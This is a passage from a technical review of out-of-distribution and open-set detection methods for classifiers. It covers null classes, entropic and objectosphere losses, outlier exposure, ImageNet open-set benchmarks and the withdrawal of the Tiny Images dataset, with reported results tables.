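One attack adds the same fixed pattern to every picture. It initially succeeded 82% of the time, and retraining on 50,000 altered pictures cut this to 13%. DeepFool, which uses the network's gradients to calculate a separate small change for each picture, succeeded 99% of the time before retraining. The retrained network classified 90.13% of the old DeepFool images correctly, but a new DeepFool attack on it again succeeded 99% of the time. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to the attack's access to the retrained network's gradients. Their pictures remained recognisable, so the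 experiment did not test confident predictions on nonsense images. It does show that retraining can appear much more successful when the attack cannot adapt to the new network.

### Null images built from digits

All of these remedies used negatives from attacks. Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, instead designed negatives for MNIST, with an extra "null" class, by considering which parts of the input space the digits should not occupy.

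Roos begins with three-pixel images, so every possible image is a point in a cube. The two known classes are upward and downward brightness ramps across two neighbouring pixels. A network trained only on ramps divides the whole cube between the two classes. When uniform random noise makes up half of the training examples, the network learns two small regions fitting closely around the real ramps and assigns the rest of the cube to the null class.

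Random noise works in this example because there is so little space to fill. The network saw roughly 15,000 noise images during training, enough for a grid with about 25 points along each edge of the cube. A grid that fine for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image would need about 10^1096 points. Roos therefore added two kinds of null image that lie closer to real digits:

- Mixed digits are the average of two pictures from different classes, such as a 3 laid over a 7. They fall between the known classes.
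- Shuffled digits are real digits cut into square tiles and rearranged. They keep the strokes and contrast of handwriting but usually lose the shape of the digit.

Roos trained networks on every combination of noise, mixed and shuffled images, with null images making up half of the training examples. He repeated each version 30 times with different random starting values. Accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at about 99%, slightly below that of networks trained without null images.

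Roos tested the networks on real digits altered by a single gradient step of varying size, measured on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Small steps left the digit readable, while large ones often made it unrecognisable. Networks trained on noise alone did only slightly better than ordinary ones. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly found that training on noise didn't protect a network from noise altered by one gradient step. Training on mixed digits prevented most misclassifications at steps up to about 0.6, and training on shuffled digits prevented most at steps of about 0.5 or more. Networks trained on both misclassified almost no images at any step size.

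Roos explains this geometrically. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so real digits lie near the corners of the space of possible images. A gradient step moves an image away from its corner and towards another. Small steps end up between corners, where mixed digits also lie, so training on mixed digits teaches the network to label that region null. Large steps can end up near corners that belong to no real digit, which is where shuffled digits lie.

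The networks achieved this mostly by putting nearly all images altered by more than 0.1 in the null class, including many that a person could easily read. This might be acceptable for a postal machine that passes rejected envelopes to a human, though that person could have to read a lot of them.

A more serious weakness is that Roos calculated the altered images from an ordinary network, so none of the attacks used the gradients of the null-trained networks he tested. The images still caused errors in the noise-trained networks, so switching networks doesn't fully explain the success of the mixed and shuffled digits. But the test resembles giving network 15 the images that had fooled network 1. Roos used only the single-step attack and says that stronger attacks and photographs still need testing. An evolutionary search against his best network would show whether mixed and shuffled digits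 protect it any better than 19,000 CPPN images protected network 15.

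## Handwritten letters as negatives for a digit classifier

Dhamija and colleagues trained a digit classifier to reject handwritten letters two years before Roos made his null images by mixing and cutting up digits. They wanted to know whether such a network would also reject kinds of writing it had never seen. They compared adding an extra class with two training methods of their own that add no output. All of their outliers came from datasets, so their results don't cover deliberate searches for fooling images.

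### Negatives in training and unknowns in use

Dhamija and colleagues treat the set of classes that an input could belong to as infinite. The classifier has to recognise a finite number of these classes and reject the rest. Developers can collect training examples from only a few of the classes to be rejected. The paper calls these few classes "known unknowns", and their examples are the negatives. The other classes to be rejected are "unknown unknowns", which appear only when the classifier is in use.

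A fair test of a remedy therefore needs outliers from classes that were not used as negatives in training. Otherwise, the test mainly shows that the network can recognise another class it was trained on, as network 15 did with leftover fooling images in the 2015 experiment.

In the first experiment, the known classes were the MNIST digits and the negatives were handwritten Latin letters collected by NIST, the US standards institute. Three other datasets supplied the unseen outliers:

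- 10,032 handwritten characters in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali
- 18,724 images from NotMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in many typefaces
- 10,000 colour photographs from CIFAR-10

NotMNIST is a weaker test of new classes than the other two because its letters also appear among the negatives and only their style is new.

The second experiment used photographs. CIFAR-10 supplied the known classes, and the negatives came from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 superclasses. Dhamija and colleagues used half of the superclasses as negatives in training and kept the other half as unseen outliers. They also tested the network on 26,032 images from the Street View House Numbers dataset (SVHN).

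### Shrinking the response to negatives

Both new methods rely on the layer just before the logits, which turns each image into a list of numbers called the feature vector, F(x). Each class has one weight per feature, and its logit is the sum of the features multiplied by those weights. If the network adds no constants to these sums, halving the feature vector halves every logit and the differences between them. In the earlier toy example, the logits (4, 1, 0) gave the first class a probability of 93.6%. Halving them to (2, 0.5, 0) reduces this to 73.6%, and a feature vector of length zero gives every class a probability of one third.

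Dhamija and colleagues found that an ordinary digit network already produces shorter feature vectors for unfamiliar images. The average length was 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for unseen outliers. Their methods increase this difference.

The entropic open-set loss trains the network towards the uniform target on negatives. It uses the same two penalties as outlier exposure, which was proposed the same year, but gives each negative the same weight as a known example. Dhamija and colleagues prove that a feature vector of length zero minimises the penalty on negatives. The loss therefore tends to shorten the feature vectors of negatives, but a long vector can also minimise the penalty if it is orthogonal to every class's weight vector, because the logits are then equal.

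The objectosphere loss removes this loophole by adding a penalty on length itself:

- λ × max(ξ − ‖F(x)‖, 0)² if x belongs to a known class
- λ × ‖F(x)‖² if x is a negative

Here, ‖F(x)‖ is the length of the feature vector, ξ is the minimum length wanted for known classes, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With ξ = 10, a digit whose feature vector has length 7 gets a penalty of 9λ, and one whose vector has length 12 gets none. A letter whose vector has length 7 gets a penalty of 49λ. For negatives, the combined loss has a single minimum, at length zero.

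Raising ξ helps only if it widens the gap in feature length between known and unknown inputs. *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023) points out that a larger ξ also lengthens the features of unknown inputs, and that smaller last-layer weights can compensate for the larger scale.

On digits, both losses widened this gap. The features of digits were about three times as long as those of unseen outliers in the ordinary network, about 33 times as long with the entropic loss, and about 35 times as long with the objectosphere loss. Both losses also spread the probabilities for unseen outliers more evenly across the classes. Average entropy, which is 0 when one class gets all the probability and 2.30 when ten classes share it equally, rose from 0.32 to 1.98 with the entropic loss and 2.03 with the objectosphere loss.

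### The open-set classification curve

A classifier that rejects outliers also has to label the remaining images correctly, which AUROC doesn't measure. A digit classifier that confidently labelled every 3 as an 8 could still have a perfect AUROC, as long as every outlier got lower confidence than every digit.

Dhamija and colleagues therefore introduced the open-set classification rate curve. For a confidence threshold θ, it compares two numbers:

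- The correct classification rate is the share of known-class test images for which the correct class has the highest probability and that probability exceeds θ.
- The false-positive rate is the share of outliers to which the classifier gives some known class with a probability of at least θ.

Each threshold gives one point on the curve. When θ is so low that the classifier accepts everything, the correct classification rate equals ordinary accuracy. As θ rises, the classifier accepts fewer outliers but also rejects some images it would have classified correctly. The curve lets us compare two methods at the same false-positive rate, even if one gives systematically higher confidences than the other. For a network with an extra class, the curve uses only the probabilities of the known classes.

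The table shows correct classification rates for the digit experiment. The percentage in each heading is the false-positive rate.

| Training | Devanagari, 0.01% | Devanagari, 0.1% | Devanagari, 1% | NotMNIST, 1% | CIFAR-10, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no negatives | 0% | 0% | 7.8% | 49.5% | 92.9% |
| Extra class | 0% | 44.0% | 75.3% | 90.7% | 97.3% |
| Entropic loss | 71.4% | 87.5% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
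| Objectosphere loss | 73.5% | 91.1% | 96.6% | 95.6% | 97.9% |

Training on letters helped the network reject Devanagari characters. When set to reject 99% of them, the ordinary network also rejected or misread 92% of the digits. That share fell to about 25% with the extra class and about 4% with the entropic loss.

The 0.01% column depends on very few images, because a false-positive rate of 0.01% allows only one mistake among 10,032 characters. The extra class's score of 0% means a handful of Devanagari characters got about as much confidence as the clearest digits. The 0.1% and 1% columns, which allow about 10 and 100 mistakes, are more reliable and rank the methods in the same order. At 10%, the extra class reached 93.1% and the entropic loss 97.9%, so the choice of method matters most when few false positives are acceptable.

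The difference between the two new losses, entropic and objectosphere, is too small to rank them. Dhamija and colleagues report that, with some random starting values, the entropic loss did as well as the objectosphere loss or better.

The digit network reduced every image to two features, so Dhamija and colleagues could plot its responses on a plane. With an extra class, most Devanagari characters landed in the region the network had learned for letters, but many others landed near the origin or among the neighbouring digits. The researchers argue that an extra class is restrictive because it forces the network to put all outliers in one part of feature space, even those that share strokes with a digit. The new losses let an outlier share features with a digit as long as its feature vector is short.

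A two-dimensional feature space may exaggerate this problem, since the extra class gets only one wedge of the plane, between two digits. The extra class did comparatively better in the photograph network, which had 1,024 features.

### House numbers reverse the ranking

In the photograph experiment, Dhamija and colleagues also tried a scaled version of the objectosphere method, which multiplies the classifier's confidence by the length of the feature vector before applying the threshold. The table again shows correct classification rates.

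| Training | Unseen CIFAR-100 superclasses, 1% | House numbers, 0.1% | House numbers, 1% | House numbers, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no negatives | 23.4% | 29.5% | 46.0% | 64.7% |
| Extra class | 34.3% | 30.2% | 48.0% | 69.8% |
| Entropic loss | 35.0% | 23.4% | 42.8% | 62.1% |
| Objectosphere loss | 36.0% | 33.9% | 50.7% | 68.9% |
| Objectosphere loss, scaled | 43.3% | 39.0% | 54.5% | 70.1% |

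On house numbers, the extra class beat the entropic loss at every false-positive rate, and the entropic loss did worse than training without any negatives. On the unseen CIFAR-100 superclasses, the two methods performed nearly the same.

The loophole in the entropic loss may explain this. Each of the ten classes has one list of weights, so the logits depend on at most ten independent directions in feature space. With 1,024 features, a feature vector can be long in at least 1,014 other dimensions without affecting any logit. The network can therefore give a training negative equal probabilities while leaving its features long. A somewhat different image could then have similarly long features that point slightly towards one class, which would be enough to make the classifier confident. The digit network had only two features, which left far less room for this.

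The objectosphere loss's better results fit this explanation, and Dhamija and colleagues take the scaled version's success as a sign that short features for unknowns matter. But they report feature lengths only for the digit network, so they don't show that the entropic loss left long features in the photograph network.

The objectosphere loss is harder to use because it has two parameters to choose, λ and ξ. Dhamija and colleagues suggest training on about half of the negative classes and choosing the values that work best on the other half. This simulates unseen classes but requires extra training runs.

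### Letters teach more than photographs

Dhamija and colleagues also found that a digit network trained with letters as negatives rejected CIFAR photographs, but one trained with CIFAR photographs as negatives did not become robust to letters. They give no figures for the second network.

They attribute the asymmetry to similarity. Photographs look nothing like MNIST digits, so a network could learn to reject them by their texture or busy backgrounds. Letters have neither, so those cues don't help the network reject them. To reject letters, it has to learn how the strokes of a digit fit together. Photographs don't contain that arrangement either, so the network can reject them too.

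The finding agrees with work on face detection, where the useful negatives were scenery that the detector had mistaken for faces. It also suggests that random static is a poor negative, because it is even easier to distinguish from a digit than a photograph is. But the ordinary network already reached 92.9% on photographs without any negatives, so training on letters could improve that result only a little.

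### Larger tests on ImageNet

Ten digits and a small set of letters make an easy problem, and later researchers tried the new losses on larger ones. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 500 ImageNet classes, with negatives from Places, a collection of scene photographs. Their loss combined the entropic loss with a term for feature length.

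With ordinary softmax confidence as the score, AUROC rose from 82.3% to 91.0% on outliers from Places, but only from 78.5% to 79.5% on the other 500 ImageNet classes. The negatives also came from Places, so the larger gain is weak evidence of generalisation. On random noise, AUROC fell from 97.6% to 90.5%. When Roady and colleagues instead used Places as the known dataset and ImageNet as the source of negatives, AUROC on noise rose from 75.8% to 99.2%, so the effect on nonsense inputs depended heavily on the datasets.

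Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, designed three tests that keep negatives and unseen classes apart:

- The dog test has 116 dog breeds as known classes, 67 classes of other four-legged animals as negatives, and 166 non-animal classes as unseen outliers.
- The hunting-dog test has 30 breeds of hunting dog as known classes, 31 other breeds as negatives, and 55 classes of mostly other four-legged animals as unseen outliers.
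- The mixed test draws 151 known, 97 negative and 164 unseen classes from the same broad categories, such as birds and furniture.

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) reports the results in detail. The table shows correct classification rates at a false-positive rate of 10%. All the test photographs were new to the networks, including those from the negative classes.

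| Test and source of outliers | Softmax, no negatives | Extra class | Entropic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, negative classes | 44.1% | 61.9% | 68.4% |
| Dogs, unseen classes | 55.0% | 54.7% | 66.7% |
| Hunting dogs, negative classes | 33.9% | 46.8% | 60.6% |
| Hunting dogs, unseen classes | 44.0% | 39.7% | 47.6% |
| Mixed, negative classes | 43.3% | 55.8% | 65.6% |
| Mixed, unseen classes | 54.0% | 54.9% | 56.8% |

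Both methods learned to reject the outlier classes they had trained on, but much of the benefit disappeared on unseen ones. The entropic loss still gained nearly 12 percentage points when the unseen outliers were objects and food, which look very different from dogs. In the other two tests, it gained 3 or 4 points. The extra class gained less than one point in the mixed test and made results worse in the other two.

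The comparison put the extra class at a disadvantage, however, because Palechor and colleagues gave it the same total weight in training as a single known class. In the dog test, this made each of the 69,680 negatives count about one seventieth as much as a photograph of a dog, whereas the entropic loss gave every image full weight. They suspect their balancing was too drastic. Nguyen and colleagues had found the opposite imbalance, in favor of the extra class, essential on ImageNet.

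van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, repeated the three tests with an ordinary, unbalanced loss for the extra class, and the ranking reversed. The extra class now did best, while the uniform target and the objectosphere loss fell below training without negatives in the mixed test for most ways of scoring the outputs. They found a similar pattern on the hunting dogs with a transformer. They also changed the optimiser and the rule for stopping training, so the weighting may not explain the whole reversal.

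Their explanation is that shrinking features backfires when negatives look like members of a known class. The network can't shorten the features of the negatives without also shortening those of the class they resemble, an effect they call magnitude collapse. An extra class avoids this because the network learns to recognise negatives as a class of their own. With ten known classes and one extra class, a logit that leads each of the others by 6.9 guarantees 99% probability. Larger leads are easier to produce with long features, so training doesn't push the features of negatives to zero.

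The problem had not shown up on small benchmarks. With four CIFAR-10 classes as the known classes and CIFAR-100 classes as negatives, all the methods that used negatives beat those that didn't. Van den Bergh and colleagues still reproduced the collapse on handwriting by choosing suitable letters. They trained on digits, with the letters a to m as negatives and n to z as unseen outliers. Among the negatives, handwritten "i" and "l" often look like a 1, and "g" can look like a 9.

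Under the uniform target and the objectosphere loss, the correct classification rate for the digit 1 was between 58.1% and 88.7%, depending on the loss and the scoring method. For 9, it was between 93.6% and 97.2%, and for the other digits it exceeded 96.7%. The methods that don't shrink features, including the extra class, scored between 83.8% and 98% on all the digits. A postal machine trained with a feature-shrinking loss to ignore the letter "l" could reject many of the 1s in postcodes.

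## Outlier exposure with large collections of real images and text

Dhamija and colleagues took their negatives from a few dozen classes of letters or photographs. In the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues used a far less selective source, pictures that search engines had returned for tens of thousands of different words. Nobody can list every kind of outlier a classifier will be given, but a huge and varied collection of outliers is easy to download. They called their method outlier exposure (OE), and hoped that a network trained to give low confidence on such a collection would also do so on kinds of outlier missing from it.

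### A brief second round of training

The training objective for a classifier is the two-part sum introduced earlier, and each part pushes the logits in a different direction:

- For a known example, the derivative of the first term is p_y − 1 for the correct class's logit and p_i for every other logit. Training therefore raises the correct logit and lowers the rest.
- For a negative, the derivative of H(U; p) is p_i − 1/K for each logit, so training lowers the logits of classes with more than an equal share of the probability and raises the others.

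Suppose the toy picture with probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7% is a negative. The derivatives of H with respect to the three logits are 0.60, −0.29 and −0.32, so a training step lowers the first logit and raises the other two. The derivatives are all zero only when the three logits are equal.

Hendrycks and colleagues set λ, the weight of the negatives, to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They chose these values early on, using separate validation outliers, so that the negatives would barely affect accuracy on the known classes. The validation images included uniform noise and distorted versions of known images, such as averages of two pictures and pictures cut into 16 patches and rearranged. Hendrycks and colleagues used these images only to help choose λ, but Roos later trained on very similar mixed and shuffled digits.

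Most of the experiments started from a trained classifier. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a convolutional network for 100 epochs, or passes through the known examples, without negatives. They then fine-tuned a copy for 10 more epochs with negatives added, starting at one-hundredth of the original learning rate. They trained the text classifiers for 5 epochs and then fine-tuned them for 2.

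An epoch is one pass through the known examples, so fine-tuning doesn't have to go through the whole collection of negatives. Many of the image experiments used only about 1% of it. The CIFAR-10 error rate rose only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%.

### Separating training outliers from test outliers

Three large collections supplied the negatives:

- 80 Million Tiny Images contains web pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. It served the classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers in SVHN.
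- ImageNet-22K contains photographs from about 22,000 classes. It served the classifiers trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels, and Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene. Tiny Images was too low in resolution for these.
- WikiText-2 contains Wikipedia articles. Hendrycks and colleagues split them into sentences for the text classifiers and filtered out low-quality ones.

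The test outliers came from other sources, but the image collections still needed cleaning. *ATOM* (2020), a later paper on outlier exposure, notes that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of Tiny Images. Because of this overlap, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from Tiny Images. They also removed the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes from ImageNet-22K, because some of these served as test outliers.

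Even with the shared pictures removed, Tiny Images presumably still contained other pictures from the same categories, such as frogs, trucks and the scenes that appeared in two of the test sets. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich later offered a smaller subset in their code repository, *outlier exposure*, without the classes of CIFAR or either scene dataset.

A test can be too easy if its outliers share categories with the training outliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for outlier detection, require the two sets to have no categories in common. They say that an overlap in the benchmark's first version had silently turned detection into trivial supervised classification. Shared categories could also explain some of OE's improvement on scene photographs, but probably not its improvement on random noise, since web searches rarely return such images.

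### Results on images

The table shows results before and after fine-tuning, with softmax confidence as the score. Each figure is an average over ten runs and eight or nine sources of outliers.

| Known classes | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
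| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

Outliers are the positives here, so the CIFAR-10 figures aren't comparable with the FPR95 that Liu and colleagues reported for the same dataset.

The tests used one outlier for every five known images. With that mix, about a third of the inputs flagged by the original CIFAR-10 detector would be outliers, compared with two thirds after outlier exposure. If outliers were rarer, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

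Training with negatives from the beginning worked even better than fine-tuning with them. On CIFAR-10, it reduced FPR95 to 6.15% and the classification error to 4.26%, below the error without negatives. Hendrycks and colleagues still used fine-tuning for most experiments because it takes less time and sometimes less memory.

### Nonsense and near misses

The results behind these averages differ greatly between kinds of outlier. The next table shows FPR95 before and after OE for three kinds of artificial image, for photographs of textures, and for the real outliers most similar to the known classes. Two-value noise sets each colour value at random to one of two extremes, and blobs are computer-generated shapes with definite edges.

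| Known classes | Gaussian noise | Two-value noise | Blobs | Textures | Similar real classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.4% → 0.7% | 47.6% → 0.5% | 16.2% → 0.6% | 42.8% → 12.2% | CIFAR-100: 43.5% → 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.3% → 12.1% | 39.0% → 17.1% | 58.0% → 12.1% | 71.5% → 54.4% | CIFAR-10: 64.9% → 62.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72.6% → 45.4% | 51.7% → 49.0% | 79.4% → 0.0% | 76.4% → 4.8% | Other ImageNet classes: 67.3% → 11.6% |
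| Places365 | 37.1% → 9.4% | 60.4% → 13.5% | 73.7% → 0.1% | 84.1% → 49.9% | 69 other scene types: 87.3% → 87.5% |

Random nonsense almost stopped being a problem for the CIFAR-10 classifier, even though its negative training examples were ordinary web pictures. The Tiny ImageNet classifier still had trouble with noise. Before fine-tuning, its AUROC on Gaussian noise was 33.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually gave noise higher confidence than a real photograph.

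In two of the four cases, OE barely helped the classifier reject the outliers most similar to the classes it had learned. The Places365 classifier became no better at rejecting 69 unfamiliar kinds of scene, perhaps because its negatives came from a collection organised mainly around objects. The Tiny ImageNet classifier became much better at rejecting other ImageNet classes, but its negatives and test outliers came from the same larger collection.

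But similarity between training and test outliers doesn't explain everything. The SVHN classifier, trained with web pictures from Tiny Images as negatives, improved from 11.4% to 0.3% on icons and emojis and from 6.4% to 0.1% on photographed letters and other characters. Dhamija and colleagues had found that training a digit network with CIFAR photographs as negatives didn't make it robust to letters. The SVHN result may be better because house numbers are themselves colour photographs, which makes web pictures harder to tell from them than from MNIST digits, or because Tiny Images is far more varied than CIFAR.

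### What makes a useful negative

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried making their own negatives by adding noise to known images. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting new outliers. Like the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on noise, it had learned an easy cue that identified the negatives it was trained on but little else.

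Lee and colleagues used a more sophisticated method, generating negative examples with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains an image generator against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier alongside the GAN, so that the generator produced images near the classifier's decision boundary and the classifier learned to give them low confidence.

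On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 32.3% without negatives, 37.3% with GAN images, and 11.8% after fine-tuning the GAN-trained classifier on real pictures. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 66.6%, 66.2% and 49.0%. The GAN images raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 slightly, from 88.1% to 89.6%, but outlier exposure raised it to 97.2%.

This comparison may understate how well the GAN method can perform. Lee and colleagues had tuned it separately for each source of test outliers, but Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings throughout because, in practice, a developer wouldn't know which outliers to expect.

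The variety of the training outliers also mattered. Hendrycks and colleagues measured its effect with AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, and AUPR averages it as the detector catches more of them. With one outlier for every five known images, random guessing gives an AUPR of about 17%.

| Negatives for the CIFAR-10 classifier | Average AUPR |
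|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5% |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3% |
| Tiny Images | 90.5% |

Adding further CIFAR-100 classes barely helped. The first few rows don't separate variety from quantity, because each extra class also adds up to 500 training images. Another test allows a better comparison, because cutting Tiny Images to 50,000 pictures made a negligible difference. The full CIFAR-100 training set is the same size, but performance with it levelled off near 85%. The remaining gap therefore seems to come from what the pictures show, though the two collections may also differ in other ways.

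Training on harvested false alarms worked well in face detection, which suggests concentrating on the most difficult negatives. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this by giving difficult outliers more weight in training. Outlier detection improved on the hardest test outliers but became slightly worse on images such as noise, which lack the local patterns of a photograph. Researchers have since proposed many other ways to choose outliers.

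They also combined OE with an extra "reject" class and found that this worked less well than the uniform target. They give no figures for this comparison, and later experiments, including those by van den Bergh and colleagues, cast doubt on the ranking. Separate yes-or-no outputs for each class came closer to matching the uniform target. With these outputs, OE raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.8% to 97.1%, slightly below the 97.8% of the ordinary softmax version.

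### Using more of the classifier's answer

The highest probability leaves out some of what a fine-tuned network has learned. Suppose the network gives one picture probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and another 50%, 49.9% and 0.1%. The highest probability is 50% for both, but the second prediction almost rules out one class and is further from uniform. H(U; p) captures this difference, since it is 1.16 for the first picture and 2.77 for the second.

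Since H is lowest for a uniform prediction, −H can serve as the outlier score. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this score worked better than softmax confidence after OE, especially with many classes. It lowered FPR95 from 14.0% to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet and from 28.2% to 19.6% on Places365, but only from 9.5% to 9.0% on CIFAR-10. It also improved detection of Gaussian noise with the same fine-tuned Tiny ImageNet classifier, raising AUROC from 76.5% to 97.1%.

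Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities themselves were reasonable, which matters to someone reading a single prediction. They compared confidence with accuracy on equal numbers of known images and outliers, counting every answer on an outlier as wrong. They first divided each network's logits by a constant chosen on known images. With OE, the root mean square gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 19.4 to 9.3 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 network and from 22.3 to 4.8 points for the SVHN network.

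With a uniform target and K classes, confidence can't go below 1/K, so even a perfect ten-class network gives static a confidence of 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues corrected for this by replacing the confidence p with (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), which turns 10% into 0 and leaves 100% unchanged. Together, OE and this rescaling reduced the gap to 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on SVHN.

### Estimating how likely the picture is

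Nguyen and colleagues suggested that classifiers are easy to fool because they don't learn how probable an image is. Models that estimate this probability directly can also fail. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one such model, PixelCNN++, on CIFAR-10 photographs and found that it generally assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to the photographs. Using its probabilities to detect the house numbers as outliers gave an AUROC of only 15.8%.

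OE can be applied to such a model by changing the penalty. With L(x) for the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to image x, each pair of a known image and a negative adds:

max(0, number of pixels + L(known image) − L(negative))

The penalty is zero once L is at least 1 per pixel higher for the negative. Two epochs of this training raised AUROC on house numbers to 75.8%, and the average over all outliers from 65.8% to 83.7%. So a model of the pictures themselves still needed negatives to detect outliers well. Even with them, it was unreliable on two-value noise, where AUROC rose only from 44.2% to 56.5%.

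### Results on text

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned three text classifiers on WikiText-2. One assigned posts to 20 newsgroups, one sorted questions from the TREC dataset into 50 types, and one labelled film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. The outliers included image captions, emails, blog posts and restaurant reviews. FPR90 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 90% of outliers, so it is more lenient than FPR95.

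| Known classes | FPR90 before | FPR90 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC questions | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST film reviews | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

Replacing Wikipedia with Project Gutenberg, a collection of digitised books, gave an AUROC of 90.1% on SST, so the exact source wasn't critical. (The paper's breakdown by outlier source also averages 90.1% for SST, which suggests that it describes the Gutenberg version.)

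Processing the negatives to look more like the known text mattered more, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that it significantly improved detection. Without this processing, the network could learn a superficial cue. For example, if only the Wikipedia sentences contained capital letters, the network could identify every negative by its capitals without learning about its content.

The SST results also show that the method can flag inputs that have a valid label. One of the outlier sources was IMDB, another dataset of film reviews labelled by sentiment. OE reduced FPR90 on these reviews from 83.1% to 32.6%. This counts as a success on the benchmark, but a user who wants to know whether a review is positive would probably want an answer for an IMDB review too. The network had become better at recognising text from outside its training source, whether or not that text had a valid label.

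OE also worked on language models, which predict the next word or character. On negatives, the added penalty pushed their predictions towards a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Average FPR90 fell from 48.5% to 1.0% for a model trained on words from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, but only from 99.0% to 89.4% for one trained on characters.

### Every test was a sample

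Hendrycks and colleagues drew every test outlier from a dataset or a random generator and didn't search for inputs to which a fine-tuned network would give high confidence. Their tests are harder than checking network 15 on leftover fooling images, because most of the outliers came from sources not used for training. But network 15 passed that easier check almost perfectly and still failed when an evolutionary algorithm produced new images.

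Such failures are possible even with an FPR95 of zero, because 5% of outliers still pass as known images and the measure doesn't show how confident the network is about them. Later researchers ran worst-case tests on networks trained with OE.

### Losing the main source of negatives

80 Million Tiny Images, the collection behind the CIFAR results, is no longer officially available. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, examined several widely used image collections and found racial slurs and other offensive terms among the labels of Tiny Images. They also objected that such datasets include pictures of people who never consented to this use. According to its creators, 23% of the images in Tiny Images showed people.

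The labels were assigned automatically. Fox News reported that the creators, Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman, had copied 53,464 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and downloaded search-engine results for each. They withdrew the collection in summer 2020, after reports about Prabhu and Birhane's findings. Their statement, quoted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020), said the images were too numerous and too small for manual checks to guarantee that all offensive content was removed. They asked researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies.

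OE ignores the labels of its outlier images, so the slurs in those labels never became training targets. But the classifiers did train on the images, so repeating the original CIFAR experiments exactly requires the withdrawn data.

One replacement is 300K Random Images, a smaller subset that Hendrycks and colleagues prepared by removing images with overlapping classes or divisive metadata. Later papers use it, including *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). It is much smaller and cleaner than the withdrawn collection, but its images still come from there. Its size should not be a problem, since 50,000 images had been nearly enough.

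Other replacements come from ImageNet. *ATOM* used a lower-resolution version alongside Tiny Images. Zhang and colleagues provide TIN-597 as the training outliers for CIFAR experiments. They use the other 800 classes as outliers for a 200-class version of ImageNet, but specify no training outliers for the full 1,000-class version.

### Plain outlier exposure on full-size ImageNet

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues report in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* that the researchers who introduced outlier exposure couldn't get it to work on full-size ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and images of 224 by 224 pixels, although it had worked on the smaller images of Tiny ImageNet.

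More recent results show some benefit. Shen, Fang and colleagues (*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with Tiny ImageNet as outliers, and an ImageNet network with a processed version of ImageNet's larger collection. Like Liu and colleagues, they count known images as the positives in FPR95. Mahalanobis++, another recent detector, uses no outliers in training.

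| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.2% | 90.6% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 13.8% | 97.5% | 61.9% | 81.6% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 19.6% | 95.9% | 49.5% | 88.1% |

OE still beats Mahalanobis++ on CIFAR-10 but loses to it on ImageNet. OE's gain over softmax confidence on ImageNet may not come entirely from the negatives, because accuracy on the known classes also rose from 68.7% to 75.9% during fine-tuning.

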